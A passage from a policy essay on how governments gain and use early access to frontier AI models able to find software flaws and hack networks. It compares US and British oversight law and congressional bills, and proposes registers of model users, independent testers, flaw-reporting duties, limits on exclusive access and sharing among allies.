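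The case weakens contracts as a way to limit state use. A developer can decline to sell to a government, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. But if the appeals ruling stands, a developer that insists on limits may also lose business with military contractors. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Another developer might reasonably conclude that it can't afford to add a limit on hacking foreign networks.

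### What the law already controls

American and British law control government hacking mainly by deciding who must approve an operation and who must hear about it.

| Activity | Who approves it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| US military cyber operations | The president, or the defence secretary under delegated powers | Congress's defence committees, which receive notice of sensitive operations within 48 hours and regular briefings |
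| US covert action, meant to influence events abroad without revealing the American role | The president, in writing | Congress's intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts; in exceptional cases, only eight senior members |
| US foreign espionage | The intelligence agencies, under presidential rules | The intelligence committees, which the agencies must keep "fully and currently informed" |
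| British intelligence hacking with a link to the British Isles | A minister and, except in urgent cases, a senior judge | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a committee of Parliament |
| British intelligence hacking abroad without such a link | A minister, who can act without a judge's approval | The same commissioner and committee |

In 2018 Congress classified secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the rules on covert action. An operation against a foreign power grid can therefore require a written decision by the president if the CIA carries it out, but not if US Cyber Command does. Judges have almost no role when the NSA breaks into a foreigner's computer abroad. British judges have a larger role, but mainly when an operation has a domestic connection.

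Neither country's rules on hacking require separate approval when an agency acquires a much better model. Legislators may learn about an operation without learning that a model made it ten times cheaper. A large increase in the number of operations could also overwhelm oversight. A committee that receives 20 notices a year can examine each one but would struggle with 200, and most espionage doesn't produce individual notices.

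### The proposals in Congress

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
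| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Rules for release | Models must meet government safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
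| Status in early December | Discussion draft | New bill | Revised bill |

The SAFE AI Act would have the most effect on who holds a model, because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. The developer's own staff are always the first to hold a withheld model, and few existing rules apply to them. The sponsors also want incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses an immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, almost four times as long as GLM-5.3's weights took to follow Mythos Preview.

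The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported that version, explains that the bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision dropped this provision, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new bill.

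The main risk with all three is that the government blocks a model's public release but still uses the model. Suppose the Commerce Department refuses to let a developer release a model because criminals could hack with it. The developer might still supply it to the NSA under a classified contract, which would make the agency one of the model's only outside users. To prevent this, either the power to block releases or a separate rule would have to cover government customers.

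### A register of users

The simplest new rule would be a public register of every organisation with access to each restricted model. For each one, the developer would list the date access began, the permitted purpose and any safeguards the organisation can switch off. The developer could describe a secret agency by type, for example as one American intelligence agency with permission for offensive work.

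A narrower idea is to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, describes a project on such criteria in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the choice of these partners among the questions the order leaves open. Published criteria would show the public how the government means to choose partners but, unlike a register, would not reveal which ones it chose.

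A register would have made the NSA's access to Mythos public in April without a leak. Intelligence officials would object that rivals could learn from it which model to steal and what kind of attack to expect. They would probably demand exemptions. A predecessor of the FRONTIER Act allowed developers to remove information from their public reports for national-security reasons, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If every intelligence agency used such an exemption, the register would omit the users who matter most to state power.

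As a compromise, a developer could publish how many intelligence agencies have access to a model, and whether any of them may use it offensively, without naming them. There is a precedent in US law, which since 2015 has let telephone and internet companies report in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, how many national-security requests they receive.

An auditor could detect a false register by comparing it with the developer's contracts, accounts and records of where the developer has sent copies of the weights. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supports putting independent monitors inside AI companies, and monitors with security clearances could make this comparison. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor would find it much harder to notice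 an approved contractor passing its results to an agency.

### Assessing government customers

Developers could also estimate how much a model would help an expert agency by having two equally skilled teams attack similar simulated networks, one with the model and one with the agency's usual tools. If the team with the model needed 20 hours per network and the other needed 100, the agency could use the model to attempt about five times as many targets with the same staff. The developer would then consider whether the likely targets have a comparable model, what oversight the agency faces, and whether the agency could use the model on its own country's citizens.

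No developer appears to do this for hacking. Microsoft's threshold for expert actors comes closest to measuring the gain. Anthropic's recommendation about "top-tier states" concerns the customer, but it applies only to the company's threshold on automated research. A full assessment would identify models that add little to crime but give one agency a large advantage, which current frameworks miss.

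A developer can defend the comparison between teams more easily than a judgement of the customer. A company that rated governments would offend some of its largest customers and might favour its own country. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions when the company had asked for only two limits. A developer could avoid some of these problems by publishing the measured gain and letting a legislature or a court decide about the customer.

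If developers had to assess in every system card how much state agencies would gain from the model, readers would notice a missing assessment. A misleading one would be harder to spot, because agencies keep their actual gains secret. An official with access to classified records, such as an inspector general, could compare the assessment with the agency's later use of the model and tell the legislature if the two differed widely.

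### Separating testers from hackers

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director makes the decision on the government's cyber threshold. The government could give that decision to a body that conducts no intelligence operations. Third Way, an American think tank, calls CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release. The SAFE AI Act would give the department the power to block a release.

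CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in reviews under the order. If CAISI made the decision, the deciding agency would no longer get longer exclusive access to a useful hacking tool by ruling strictly.

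The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a testing requirement works only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allow. It also points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers. CAISI would still need the NSA's help with codebreaking and classified networks. The NSA could give advice, or run agreed tests under supervision, without deciding the result.

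Keeping testing bodies formally separate from intelligence agencies may not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute is not an intelligence agency, but Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through it. A stricter rule would allow testers to use a model only for testing, on computers that intelligence staff can't reach, and would require a new agreement with the developer for any other use. Testing takes a fairly predictable amount of computing power, so an auditor could look for accounts that used far more than their tests required. This would catch large-scale use, but not a tester who told a colleague at an intelligence agency about a few software flaws the model had found.

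### Reporting flaws from early access

A government that gets early access to a model could be required to report the software flaws it finds using the model. For example, agencies might have seven days to tell a software maker about any flaw in its widely used commercial products. The normal review, which lets agencies argue for keeping a flaw secret, would not apply during the early-access period. Software used only by a foreign military would need an exemption, because no government will help a rival fix its missile controls.

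Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this rule, but Cybersecurity Dive describes a related provision in a House bill. It would require AI companies to give American developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws. This would shorten an agency's lead by helping the people who repair software find flaws themselves. Combining the rule with this provision would help most, because a software maker could immediately start work on the agency's reports and then look for flaws the agency had missed.

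Agencies could respond by searching less for flaws during early access and waiting until the rule no longer applied. This would lose some of the defensive benefit that justifies giving them the model early. The rule might also prevent them from using a flaw they needed for an urgent operation, so it would probably need an emergency exception, which an agency could overuse.

Concealing flaws would leave some evidence. Suppose an agency finds 40 flaws in a browser and reports 10. The browser's maker later searches with the same model and finds 80% of the 40, including about 24 that the agency never reported. This wouldn't prove the agency had known about them, because different searches find different flaws. But if the model's software automatically stored a digital fingerprint of every finding, as Anthropic does in its public ledger, an inspector could check whether the agency had found the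 same 24.

### An end date for exclusive access

Whoever grants early access could announce in advance when it will end. After that date, the developer would have to offer the same capability to a wider group of defenders or publish a reason for the delay. The June order partly does this by limiting the government's early access to 30 days. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and Trump declined to sign it because he feared it would slow innovation.

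The difference between 30 and 90 days is large compared with how long a lead lasts. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 143 days after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Thirty days is about a fifth of that period, and 90 days is more than three-fifths. But the order's limit ends when other trusted partners get the model, and those partners may all be American, so the limit does little for foreign software makers.

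A fixed date could also force a developer to release a dangerous model widely before anyone had fixed the flaws it finds, so the rule would work better if it ended exclusive access without requiring public release. After 30 days, for instance, the developer might have to give access to any software maker that met published security requirements, regardless of its country.

New models would weaken the rule. If a better model appeared every 60 days and an agency had exclusive access to each for the first 30, it would be the only user of the best model half the time. An annual limit on total exclusive days would address this more directly. If the developer had published the start date, everyone waiting for the model would notice a missed end date. A government could still extend its lead by quietly asking the developer to delay the wider release, so developers would have to report such requests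 to an independent inspector.

### Sharing access among allies

Allies could agree to receive restricted models on the same day, which would go further than the access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski propose. Testing bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could also share the work of evaluating each model. These steps would protect more networks and make it harder for one government to use access as a bargaining tool.

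Sharing a model with allies increases the risk of theft, since each copy of the weights needs protection. Hosted access reduces this risk but leaves the ally dependent on the developer. Sharing also does not help countries outside the group. If the members' signals-intelligence agencies all received the model, a government in Africa or South America might face five agencies with the same advantage instead of one. Limiting shared access to defensive bodies would help, although several of those bodies are part of intelligence agencies.

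This rule would be the easiest of these to monitor, because an ally knows immediately when it doesn't receive a promised model, as British officials did when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to their testers.

### Elected governments and rivals

The best objection to these changes is that an elected government has a right to this capability. Voters can remove it, courts can restrain it and a legislature funds its agencies. Intelligence can reveal an attack before it happens, and hacking may let a government avoid bombing. Company executives have no comparable mandate. Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Anthropic's terms permitted offensive cyber operations.

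This is a strong argument against letting developers veto particular operations. It is a weaker argument for keeping secret who holds a model, because voters and legislators can't control an advantage they don't know about. A register with broad categories, or a separate testing body, would leave the final decision with elected officials and give them better information. The argument also doesn't apply to every government that might buy a model. The Emirati government that probably targeted Ahmed Mansoor, for example, did not face elections of this kind.

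"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The government that uses the model also writes many of the rules, and the law protects foreigners from government spying much less than it protects citizens. The limit might work better if legislators first updated surveillance law to account for models that can read everything an agency collects.

China is unlikely to stop sharing reported flaws with its intelligence service just because the United States discloses more. If American agencies had to disclose every flaw they found during early access, they would lose some tools while Chinese agencies kept theirs. A short period of exclusive access has a similar drawback, since a rival may use its own unreleased model for as long as it likes.

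Disclosure also benefits the country that discloses. When an American agency reports a flaw in Windows and Microsoft repairs it, Chinese hackers lose the chance to use it against American hospitals and government agencies. The United States depends heavily on commercial software, so it gains a lot from these repairs. Whether the gain exceeds the loss depends on the flaw, so a rule limited to widely used software is easier to justify than one covering every flaw an agency finds.

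Competition with rivals is a much weaker reason to reject the other changes. The NSA could hack as well as before if CAISI set the threshold, or if a register stated that one unnamed intelligence agency had a model. China's behaviour also gives an American or British agency no reason to use a model for mass surveillance of its own citizens.
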